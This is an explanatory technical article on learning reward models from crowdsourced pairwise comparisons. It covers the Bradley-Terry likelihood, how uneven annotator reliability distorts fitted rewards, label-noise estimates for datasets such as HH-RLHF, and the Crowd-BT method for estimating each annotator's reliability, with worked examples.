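# Learning reward models from crowdsourced pairwise preferences when annotators differ in reliability

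## How is a reward model fitted from pairwise comparisons?

A reward model is a function that takes an item (a chatbot's reply, a search result, a few seconds of robot movement) and returns a number that is higher for items people like better. Developers build one when they cannot write down what makes an item good but can find people who recognise a good one. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards replies with higher scores. Search engines and recommender systems need a similar function to rank documents.

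Reward models are fitted to human judgments, many of which come from paid crowdworkers. Services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk supply large numbers of judgments cheaply, but the workers vary considerably in care and skill. A model fitted with equal weight on every worker's judgments will learn from the bad ones as well as the good. Most methods for deciding which workers to trust build on the standard way of fitting a reward model, which does not distinguish between workers.

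### Why people compare instead of scoring

An annotator, the person who supplies the judgments, usually sees a query, meaning one pair of items, and picks the better one rather than giving a numerical score. That pick is the label. Some interfaces allow more answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could pick the better clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them.

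People use rating scales differently, which is the main argument against asking annotators to score items out of ten. A strict annotator's 6 may mean the same as a lenient annotator's 8, so averaging the two mixes the quality of the item with the habits of the annotators. Both annotators can still agree on which of two items is better.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested numerical scoring against pairwise comparison on Mechanical Turk. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each, randomly assigning each person to give numbers or compare pairs, and then converted the numbers into comparisons so that both groups could be judged the same way. When the task was to estimate distances between cities, people who gave numbers ordered 46% of pairs wrongly, against 17% for people who compared. Comparing was also faster, with a median time of 84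 seconds against 305. The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, which have no right answer, so the researchers measured disagreement instead and found 31% for scoring against 29% for comparing. Comparing also doesn't guarantee accuracy on hard tasks, since people asked which paragraph contained more spelling mistakes still got 40% of the comparisons wrong.

Experts also agreed more when comparing items than when rating them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists, five for each of three genres, judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement, on a coefficient from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

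Each pairwise label is a single bit that records which reply the annotator preferred, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a reply that fixes a spelling mistake and one that fixes dangerous medical advice may each beat their rival nearly every time, so the labels don't show which improvement matters more. They propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better reply. Their objection applies to trade-offs between prompts, but is much weaker against pairwise comparison itself, since their own annotators still look at two replies side by side.

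### The Bradley-Terry model and one update by hand

To learn from labels, the learner needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two items in a query. The chance that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

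Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.731, and a gap of 4 gives 0.982.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions about annotators needed for this formula. Each annotator perceives each item's true reward plus a private error, and picks the item that looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry probability follows exactly. A Gaussian distribution instead gives the older Thurstone model, which behaves very similarly in practice but takes more computation.

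Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. If the winner is the item that the annotator picked, the log-likelihood is a sum over all labels:

L = Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Machine-learning researchers usually minimise the negative of this sum, which they call the cross-entropy loss. For a single label with gap Δ = r(winner) − r(loser), the derivative of log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is 1 − σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) is the model's probability for the observed label.

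Suppose that r(A) is 2, r(B) is 1, and an annotator picks A. The model's predicted probability of this outcome was 0.731, so the weight of the update is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. With a step size of 0.1, r(A) rises by 0.0269 to 2.0269 and r(B) falls by the same amount to 0.9731. The gap widens from 1 to about 1.054, which raises the predicted probability of A to about 0.74. If the annotator had picked B, the update would have had a weight of 0.731, lowering r(A) and raising r(B), and the gap would have narrowed to about 0.854.

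A surprising label therefore moves the rewards more than an expected one. The ratio between the two weights is e raised to the size of the reward gap, or about 2.7 at a gap of 1 and about 55 at a gap of 4. This is sensible when labels reflect what annotators prefer, but if an annotator chose the surprising label by accident, the learner makes one of its largest corrections based on a label that deserved very little trust.

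When several people label the same query, fitting adjusts the rewards until the predicted probability of preferring each item matches the share of annotators who chose it. If three of four annotators pick A over B, and nothing else in the data bears on the two items, A's fitted reward is higher than B's by log 3, about 1.1.

### A table of scores or a neural network

In the simplest version, r is a table with one adjustable number for each item on a fixed list. This works well for ranking competitors. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models, ranks the models this way. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, with over 26,000 per model on average. That is plenty of data to estimate each score well, and no score is needed for a model that is not yet on the list.

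In reward modelling for language models, the items are individual replies, and each reply typically appears in only one comparison, so N replies come with N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each reply, which takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. The reward model must also score replies that nobody has labelled. Computing the reward from features of the item addresses both problems. If the reward r is a linear function of the features, fitting it amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features, an extension that statisticians had explored by 1973. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual modern version, which replaces the final layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that has one output. The new layer turns the network's internal summary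 of the prompt and reply (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) into a single reward.

The loss is the same for a network as for a table of rewards, but each label affects more items. In a table, a label with a weight of 0.269 raises the winner's entry and lowers the loser's. In a network, the weight multiplies the gradient of r(winner) − r(loser) with respect to every parameter, so the rewards of similar items change too. This lets the network generalise, but it also means that one wrong label can change the rewards of items no annotator has seen.

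The same loss works for behaviour as well as text. Christiano and colleagues had the network score every time step in a segment of behaviour, such as a clip of a walking robot, and summed the scores to get the segment's reward. If the steps of one clip score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and those of another 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the totals are 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is 0.731. If the annotator does prefer it, the update raises the scores of its three steps with the same weight, 0.269, because the label applies to the whole clip. It takes many comparisons to learn which steps the annotator liked. The formula is still standard in this line of work, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses it unchanged.

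For language-model replies, the reward model gives one score to the whole text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fitted such a model with the loss above in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. To collect labels faster, they had each labeller rank four to nine replies to a prompt, then split the ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. This is a drawback when labellers may be unreliable, because one careless ranking can spoil up to 36 comparisons.

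### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. Comparisons thus determine rewards only up to an additive constant, and the modeller has to choose where zero lies. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), who introduced the annotator-weighting method Crowd-BT in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, note that the standard approach is to make the scores sum to zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that replies written by their labellers had an average reward of zero. In language-model data, annotators usually compare only replies to the same prompt, so even adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged.

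The scale of the rewards affects the probabilities. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881. The scale can be determined only because the formula fixes the spread of every annotator's errors in advance at one standard unit.

Sometimes no best-fitting table of scores exists. With two items and a single label, in which A beat B, the log-likelihood is −0.313 when A's score is 1 higher than B's, −0.0067 when it is 5 higher and −0.000045 when it is 10 higher. It keeps rising as the gap grows and never reaches a maximum. Chen and colleagues give a less obvious case with four items. A and B have each beaten the other once, and so have C and D, but A has also beaten C, and B has beaten D. Raising the scores of A and B equally and lowering those of C and D equally leaves the gap within each pair unchanged and makes the other two labels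 more probable, so the likelihood again has no maximum.

The general condition comes from a theorem that Lester Ford proved in 1957, restated in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022). In the comparison graph, each label is an arrow from the loser to the winner. Once the zero is fixed, a unique finite solution exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that arrows lead from any item to any other. Equivalently, no group of items can be undefeated against all the rest. Queries that link all the items are not enough. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, Ford's condition also depends on the results, so it can't be checked before the labels are collected.

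The usual fix is to add a small amount of made-up comparison data so that no item remains unbeaten. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes a method that adds a small constant to every item's count of wins over every other item. Chen and colleagues instead add an imaginary item that has beaten each real item once and lost to it once.

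In language-model data, most replies appear in only one comparison, so the graph splits into thousands of separate pairs, and scores fitted separately for each reply can't be compared across pairs. A network reduces this problem by scoring every reply with the same parameters. But if it is flexible enough to order every training pair correctly, it can still keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores. Christiano and colleagues limited this by penalizing large parameters. Ouyang and colleagues found that a single pass over the shuffled comparisons was enough to overfit, and fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

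### From one judge to a crowd

In a crowdsourced dataset, each record also includes an annotator identifier, as in "annotator 17 preferred A to B". The plain Bradley-Terry likelihood ignores the identifier and pools all the labels. It allows for annotator error but assumes that everyone errs to the same degree. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the query, but they too used one rate for everyone.

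How much a learner can do with the annotator identifiers depends on which annotators labelled which queries. In overlapping labelling, several annotators receive the same query, so each label has co-labels, which are the labels that others gave to that query. Zhao and colleagues had all five experts in a genre compare the same 612 pairs of paintings. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, call repeated labelling a standard way to reduce noise when the workers' reliability is unknown.

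Under disjoint labelling, each query goes to only one annotator. The same budget then covers more distinct queries, but an annotator's labels can't be compared with other people's labels on the same queries. They can only be checked indirectly, by seeing whether they fit a reward model that mostly reflects other people's labels. If the reward model is a table with a separate score for each item, this check requires annotators to have judged some of the same items, whereas for a neural network similar items can be enough. Whitfill and Slocum observe that real preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for any two replies to a prompt, so the indirect check is often the only one available.

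Annotators themselves fall roughly into four kinds, according to how often their labels match the true preference.

| Kind | Chance that a label is correct | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | close to 1 | attention, and a grasp of the task |
| Noisy | between 0.5 and 1 | haste, fatigue or lack of expertise |
| Spammer | 0.5 | clicking at random for the pay, or a bot |
| Adversarial | below 0.5 | malice, or a misreading of the criteria |

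Spammers and adversarial annotators, in the bottom two rows, need different treatment. A spammer's labels contain no information about the items, so the learner can do no better than ignore them. An adversarial annotator who is wrong 90 times in 100 is as informative as one who is right 90 times in 100, provided that the learner detects this and reverses the labels. Some spammers don't answer at random. Bugakova and colleagues mention workers who give the same answer every time, such as always choosing the item on the left. If the interface shuffles the positions, these workers' labels are as uninformative about the items as random clicks.

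A single odd label is not enough to identify the kind of annotator who produced it. Some annotators really do prefer the less popular document, and even a careful one will sometimes pick the document with the slightly lower reward.

The true preferences and the annotators' reliabilities are both unknown, and estimating either requires the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for fitting models with hidden variables, treats the true preferences as hidden and starts from a guess at the rewards and reliabilities, for instance that all annotators are fairly reliable. It then alternates between computing the probability of each hidden preference under the current guess and refitting the rewards and reliabilities with those probabilities as weights. No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can settle on a local rather than a global optimum, so the starting guess matters.

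## When does treating all annotators alike damage the reward model?

Ignoring annotator identifiers does little damage to the reward model when mistakes are spread evenly across all queries, but much more when they are concentrated on particular queries or when a flexible network fits individual mistakes. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of the damage unless one also knows how they are distributed across queries.

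### Errors that only shrink the gaps

The simplest account of an unreliable annotator is the label-flip model, in which the annotator reports the true preference with a fixed probability η and its reverse otherwise. This η is the annotator's reliability. If p = σ(r(A) − r(B)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the true preference is for A, the chance that the label favours A is

q = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p), which rearranges to q − ½ = (2η − 1)(p − ½).

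Suppose the developer assigns annotators to queries at random. Because q is linear in η, the expected share of labels for A depends on individual annotators' reliabilities only through their average. If that average is above one half, 2η − 1 is positive and q lies on the same side of one half as p, so with enough labels, most of them favour the better item.

The fitted gap is smaller than the true one, though. Take an average reliability of 0.8 and a true gap of 3, so that p is 0.953. The share of labels for A is then 0.8 × 0.953 + 0.2 × 0.047 = 0.772, and the Bradley-Terry gap that matches this share is log(0.772 / 0.228), or about 1.22. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more:

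| True gap | Fitted gap at average reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 1.38 |

However large the true gap, the fitted one never exceeds log(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39.

A developer who only uses the reward model to pick the best of several replies can ignore this shrinkage. The size of the rewards matters in reinforcement learning, where the usual objective, as Liu and colleagues explain, is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. If rewards shrink to 40% of their true size, the penalty counts for two and a half times as much relative to the reward. The developer can compensate by lowering the penalty.

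Uneven shrinkage can also misorder items that nobody compares directly. Let A, B, C and D have rewards 6, 4, 2 and 0, and suppose annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The fitted gap between A and D is 1.38. The fitted gaps between B and C and between C and D are each 0.99, which puts B about 2 above D and therefore above A. This can't happen if annotators compare every pair equally often, since the better item then wins more comparisons.

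### Errors that reverse the order

When average reliability falls below one half, 2η − 1 is negative and every fitted preference reverses. At an average of 0.4, a true reward gap of 3 is fitted as about −0.37. This takes many adversarial annotators, because spammers alone can pull the average towards one half but never past it.

In at least one real case, annotators appear to have been wrong more often than right. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the simulator's own reward on two datasets in which a simulated robotic hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. The annotators may not have been wrong, though, since they may have judged the movements by something the simulator's reward leaves out.

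More data doesn't help here, and the labels don't reveal the reversal, because a mostly wrong crowd produces the same labels as a mostly right crowd with the opposite preferences. A proof in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) relies on the same symmetry. Swapping the correct and flipped labels moves the rewards learned for new examples in exactly the opposite direction.

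A crowd with good average reliability can still mislead the learner if its unreliable members are concentrated on particular queries. Let A, B and C have rewards 3, 2 and 0. A careful group with reliability 0.95 compares B with C, and a hasty group with average reliability 0.6 compares A with C.

- In the careful group, 84% of labels favour B over C, for a fitted gap of 1.68.
- In the hasty group, 59% of labels favour A over C, for a fitted gap of 0.37.

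The pooled model therefore ranks B well above A, although A is better. This happens without any adversarial annotators and with a fairly high average reliability of 0.775. Collecting more labels under the same arrangement only reduces the statistical uncertainty around the wrong order. If each group had provided half the labels for each query, the fitted gaps would have been 1.09 for A and 0.89 for B, which is the right order.

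Confounding occurs when the effect of who labelled a query is mixed up with the effect of what was in it. It can arise when workers choose their own tasks, or when a developer sends different batches of prompts to different contractors. Assigning annotators to queries at random prevents it without a statistical model of reliability.

### Few labels and flexible networks

The shares above are long-run averages, and a real query may have only one label. At an average reliability of 0.8 and a true gap of 3, a single label favours the worse item 23% of the time. A majority of three labels is wrong 13% of the time and a majority of five 8%. Extra labels help much less when the gap is small. At a true gap of 0.5, one label is wrong 43% of the time and a majority of five 36%.

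A neural network can make up for this by averaging over similar queries instead of over repeated labels. Suppose ten queries are so alike that the network gives them all the same reward gap, and nine are labeled correctly and one incorrectly. Fitting stops at a gap of log 9, about 2.2, where the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. At that point, each correct label pushes the gap up with weight 0.1 and the wrong label pushes it down with weight 0.9, so the pushes cancel.

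This cancellation requires all ten labels to affect the same parameters. A network with enough capacity can use a detail unique to the tenth query to memorise its wrong label while widening the reward gap on the other nine. A new reply that shares that detail then gets an inaccurate score. Longer training makes this worse because, without a penalty, the reward gaps keep widening, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found with graded labels.

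Ordinary training leads to memorisation only if the network can treat individual labels separately. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that ordinary training makes it inevitable. They show that the expected loss is a weighted sum of the loss on correct labels and the loss on wrong ones, so minimising it means fitting both. But this decomposition also holds in the harmless case, where minimising the loss only shrinks the reward gap.

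Their experiments are better evidence. They flipped 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies, and trained a small network on features from a frozen language model. Each label applied to a single reply, not to a comparison between replies. Ordinary training reached an R² of 0.642 on clean test data, while a method that leaves out suspicious samples reached 0.772. Without that step, the method reached 0.710, so nearly half of the gain came from not fitting every label.

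### How noisy are real preference labels?

Researchers often measure noise by how often two annotators agree, which differs from how often they are right. If two annotators err independently at the same rate e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports a typical disagreement rate of about 25% among human labellers, based on earlier studies. If all of that disagreement were error rather than difference of opinion, each labeller would be wrong about 15% of the time by this formula.

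Agreement is lower on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators. Wu also had 50 online workers relabel pairs from the dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Wu infers from the 63% figure that 10–15% of labels are wrong, which looks too low, since the formula above gives about 24%.

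Some tasks have an objective score that labels can be checked against. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019), Mechanical Turk workers watched pairs of videos of computer agents playing eight Atari games and chose which agent did better. The study collected six labels per pair, kept the most common one, and dropped ties and pairs where "Not Sure" won. The remaining labels agreed with the actual game scores 63% to 88% of the time, which is the source of the often-quoted human error range of 12% to 37%. The paper's appendix lists a worse case, the racing game Enduro, where the error was 41% and learning failed completely.

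These are error rates after a vote, but *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used the range as a guide when simulating individual annotators. If the workers erred independently and at the same rate on every pair, a 12% error after six votes would mean that each worker was wrong about a third of the time. If they all misjudged the same videos, voting would not have reduced the error, and the individual rate would also be 12%. The true individual rate could be anywhere between the two.

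In the most alarming recent estimate, Pan and colleagues report that 38.97% of HH-RLHF is potentially mislabelled. They used Cleanlab, which flags labels that disagree with a trained classifier's predictions, so the figure is not an error rate against known answers. Each sample was probably a single reply marked as chosen or rejected, rather than a comparison, because the detector examined 321,600 samples, exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs. If so, a good reply that lost to a better one would look like an error. The same detector flagged 47.77% of SHP, another comparison dataset, but only 1.4% to 6.1% of three datasets that rate each reply separately. A problem with the method would explain this pattern at least as well as careless annotators would.

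### What noise does to a trained reward model

Wu also measured the effect of noise directly, by swapping the labels on a random share of HH-RLHF's training pairs and training reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters for a single pass. For the smaller model, accuracy on 8,552 untouched test pairs fell as follows:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
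| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The average reward gap shrank much faster, halving by the time 16.3% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. This roughly matches the label-flip formula, which predicts that small gaps halve at 25%, however noisy the labels were to begin with. The formula also explains why accuracy barely moved. The smaller model did not become confidently wrong more often as the noise rose, so there was little sign of memorisation, perhaps because it saw each label only once.

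Errors did far more harm when they were concentrated on pairs with similar rewards. Wu nearly destroyed the signal in both models by swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact. The experiment involved no annotators, but annotators are also likely to make most of their mistakes when the two options are close.

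Other studies disagree on how much noise is tolerable, partly because they measure different outcomes. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites findings that a 10% label error rate can hurt the behaviour of an agent trained on the learned reward. Brown and colleagues found that their method withstood about 15% label error with a simulated hopping robot. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless answer, and found that the scaling trend from clean labels persisted. But the researchers drew that noise from the Bradley-Terry model, so it matched the fitting procedure's assumptions. Even with such noise, they suspect that averaging it out takes more comparisons.

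### When modelling reliability can pay

The main requirement is that annotators differ. If everyone has a reliability of 0.8, there is nobody to trust more than anyone else, and a single correction for the whole crowd restores the gaps. For close calls under the label-flip model, the information in a label is proportional to (2η − 1)². That makes it possible to calculate how many extra labels ideal weighting is worth in three crowds that all have the same average reliability, 0.725:

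| Crowd | Ideal weighting is worth |
|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.725 | no extra labels |
| Half at 0.95, half spammers at 0.5 | 2 times as many labels |
| Three quarters at 0.95, one quarter adversarial at 0.05 | 4 times as many labels |

These are upper limits, because they assume the learner already knows each annotator's reliability. But they are consistent with Chhan and colleagues' finding that, in simulated crowds, weighting annotators beat a majority vote mainly when error rates varied widely.

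The learner also needs enough labels from each person to estimate their reliability. A spammer who guesses at random will get five out of five queries right once in 32 attempts, on average. Even when the correct answers are known, 20 labels from someone with a reliability of 0.8 give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.09. Most of the gain from modeling reliability therefore has to come from annotators who label a lot.

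Finally, the annotators' work has to be connected through shared or similar queries. In the confounded example, 59% of the hasty group's labels favoured A over C. Reliable annotators judging a gap of 0.37 would produce the same share as unreliable ones judging a gap of 3, and no algorithm can distinguish the two cases from that query alone. To rule out the possibility that the whole crowd is mostly wrong, the developer must also either assume that most annotators are better than chance or include some gold pairs, which are queries with known correct answers.

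## How does Crowd-BT estimate each annotator's reliability?

Crowd-BT gives each annotator a reliability parameter and fits these parameters jointly with the rewards, from the same labels. Chen and colleagues designed it to rank a fixed list of documents, so in their version r is a table of scores. The same likelihood could also be used with a neural network that computes r.

### The likelihood

The starting point is the label-flip model, now with a separate η for each annotator. An annotator with reliability η picks A over B with probability

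P = η σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) σ(r(B) − r(A)).

The first term covers the case where the true preference is for A and the annotator reports it correctly. The second covers the case where the true preference is for B and the annotator reverses it. The log-likelihood is the sum of log P over all labels, where each label's P uses the η of the annotator who gave it.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, one with every reward reversed, with η as the mixing weight. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) describes it as the Bradley-Terry model combined with the Dawid-Skene model, a 1979 method for estimating how often different observers misclassify cases.

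In Crowd-BT, the "true preference" behind each label is drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and the annotator then reports or reverses it. The true preference can therefore be for the item with the lower reward. Even an annotator with η = 1 picks that item 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. A reliability of 1 means only that the annotator errs no more often than the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

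When η is 1, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. When η is 0.5, P is 0.5 whatever the rewards are, so the annotator's labels don't affect the estimated rewards. This is how Crowd-BT deals with spammers. When η is 0, a pick of A has the same probability as a perfect annotator's pick of B, so Crowd-BT reverses the label and gives it full weight.

A label is more informative about the annotator's reliability when the reward gap between the two items is larger. When the gap is very large, P is close to η if the annotator picked the better item and to 1 − η otherwise, so the label is almost a direct test of reliability. When the gap is 0, P is 0.5 for every annotator, so the label provides no information about reliability.

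*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses a model similar to Crowd-BT, but treats careless annotators as guessing instead of reversing their answers. An annotator makes an informed judgment with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. Setting q = 2η − 1 makes the two models' probabilities identical, so an η of 0.9 is the same as a q of 0.8. However, q can't go below 0, so the coin-flip model can ignore an adversarial annotator but can't learn from their labels by reversing them.

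### How far one label moves the rewards

Write Δ for r(winner) − r(loser), where the winner is the item that the annotator picked, and p for σ(Δ), the Bradley-Terry probability of a true preference for that item. Then P = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). Since the derivative of σ(Δ) is p(1 − p), the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is

d log P / dΔ = [ηp(1 − p) − (1 − η)p(1 − p)] / P.

Bayes' rule simplifies this. Given the label, the probability that the annotator reported their preference straight is c = ηp / P, and the probability that they reversed it is 1 − c = (1 − η)(1 − p) / P. Substituting both gives

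d log P / dΔ = c(1 − p) − (1 − c)p = c − p.

The quantity c is the label's credibility, the estimated probability that the label is correct. It is also the probability, given the label, that the true preference was for the winner, and p is that probability before the label is known. The gap therefore moves in proportion to c − p, the amount by which the label changes the probability.

Here are the values for an annotator who picks A when A's reward is 1 higher than B's:

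| Reliability η | Probability of the label, P | Credibility, c | Gradient on the gap, c − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Bradley-Terry) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.269 |
| 0.9 | 0.685 | 0.961 | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.232 | −0.499 |

With a step size of 0.1, the label from the annotator with reliability 0.9 widens the gap from 1 to 1.046, slightly less than the 1.054 under plain Bradley-Terry. The spammer's label changes nothing, because its credibility equals 0.731, the probability the model already gave to A being better. The adversarial annotator's label narrows the gap to 0.900, even though that annotator chose A.

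The adversarial annotator's label has more than twice the effect of the reliable annotator's because it is more surprising. The current rewards favour A, but a pick of A by someone who is usually wrong is evidence for B. A pick of B by the annotator with reliability 0.9 would have exactly the same effect.

Surprise has less influence in Crowd-BT than in plain Bradley-Terry, though. In the plain model, the weight of a label keeps rising towards 1 as the gap it contradicts grows. In Crowd-BT, a label that contradicts a large gap has two possible explanations, an unusual preference or a reversed report, and the second becomes more likely as the gap grows. For an annotator with η = 0.9:

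| Size of the contradicted gap | Weight in plain Bradley-Terry | Credibility in Crowd-BT | Weight in Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.142 | 0.124 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The weight peaks at 0.5, when the label contradicts a score gap of about 1.1, and falls towards zero as the gap grows. A careless wrong answer to an obvious query therefore has almost no effect in Crowd-BT, though it would cause one of the largest corrections in plain Bradley-Terry.

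The protection depends on η being below 1. A label that contradicts a gap of 4 still has a weight of 0.627 at η = 0.99, and 0.982 at η = 1. But if the large gap is itself a mistake, perhaps fitted from a few bad labels early on, the correct labels that contradict it get the same tiny weight.

### How labels move the reliability estimate

Once the rewards are fixed, the log-likelihood splits into a separate sum for each annotator. Each sum is concave in that annotator's η, so a single value of η maximizes it unless every query is a tie. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this value equals the average credibility of the annotator's labels if it lies strictly between 0 and 1. Credibility also depends on η, so solving the equation usually takes a few iterations.

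For example, an annotator might have a provisional η of 0.8 and three labels. The first agrees with a gap of 2, the second agrees with a gap of 1, and the third contradicts a gap of 3. The labels' credibilities are 0.967, 0.916 and 0.166, which average 0.683. Recomputing the credibilities with η = 0.683 lowers the average again, and with repeated updates the estimate settles at about 0.59.

Crowd-BT's estimate is lower than the 0.67 we would get by counting agreements (two out of three), because the annotator disagreed on the clearest query. If the annotator had instead agreed on the gaps of 2 and 3 and disagreed on the gap of 1, the estimate would have been higher than 0.67, because even reliable annotators often disagree when the gap is small.

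Crowd-BT compares each annotator's labels with the fitted rewards, never directly with other annotators' labels on the same pairs. This indirect check is therefore also possible when no two annotators label the same pair.

### Keeping the scores finite

Crowd-BT keeps the scores finite with the imaginary item mentioned earlier, which Chen and colleagues call a virtual node. The model gives it a fixed score r₀ and treats its one win and one loss against every real item as the labels of a perfect annotator. This adds a term to the log-likelihood:

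λ Σ [log σ(r₀ − r(i)) + log σ(r(i) − r₀)],

where the sum runs over all items and λ sets how much the made-up comparisons count. At λ = 1, each counts as much as a real label from a perfect annotator. The term is largest when an item's score equals r₀, so it pulls every score towards that value. Because r₀ is fixed, it also settles where zero lies, and the scores no longer have to sum to zero.

With two items and one label, plain Bradley-Terry has no finite solution, but regularization gives one. If a perfect annotator has picked A over B once, the fitted score gap is about 2.8 at λ = 0.1, 1.5 at λ = 0.5 and 1.1 at λ = 1. With many labels per item, the real data outweigh the regularization, and Chen and colleagues note that a sufficiently small λ does not change the ranking. If gold pairs are available, they suggest choosing λ by its accuracy on them.

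### Fitting scores and reliabilities in turn

The full objective is not concave when scores and reliabilities vary together, so Chen and colleagues optimise them alternately:

1. Choose starting values for the reliabilities.
2. Hold the reliabilities fixed and improve the scores with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the objective.
3. Hold the scores fixed and improve the reliabilities with Newton's method, moving any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.
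4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Aczel and colleagues object that gradient-based fitting isn't guaranteed to converge, and they fit their own model with EM, which never lowers the likelihood. Their objection is stronger against versions that take gradient steps of a preset size. The alternating procedure can't lower its objective either if each half accepts only steps that raise it. Both approaches can still stop at a local optimum. The alternating procedure is also slow. It took 84 seconds when Shejole and colleagues ran it on about 12,000 comparisons, while plain Bradley-Terry took 1.4 seconds.

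The starting values determine whether the algorithm finds a solution or its mirror image, in which all the rewards are reversed around r₀ and every η is replaced by 1 − η. The two fit the labels equally well because the same labels could come from a mostly right crowd or from a mostly wrong one with the opposite preferences.

Chen and colleagues recommend starting every η at 1 as long as the average annotator is better than a spammer. The first round of score fitting is then ordinary Bradley-Terry, and the first reliability estimates measure how well each annotator agrees with the pooled ranking. They consider this better than the usual practice of trying many random starts because it uses the fact that most annotators are good. Starting every η at 0.5 would be the worst choice because no label would influence the scores, so the fit would not progress.

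The other option is to test each annotator on a few gold pairs and start η at the share they get right. Five gold pairs give only a rough estimate, since an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 will get all five right about a third of the time. But the estimate only has to start the algorithm closer to the correct solution than to its mirror image, and the remaining labels then refine it. If no expert is available, a developer can treat a query as a gold pair when more than ten annotators have labelled it and at least 90% of them agree. Crowd-BT only needs gold pairs when the crowd may be mostly wrong, so Shejole and colleagues overstate the requirement when they count it as a drawback of the method.

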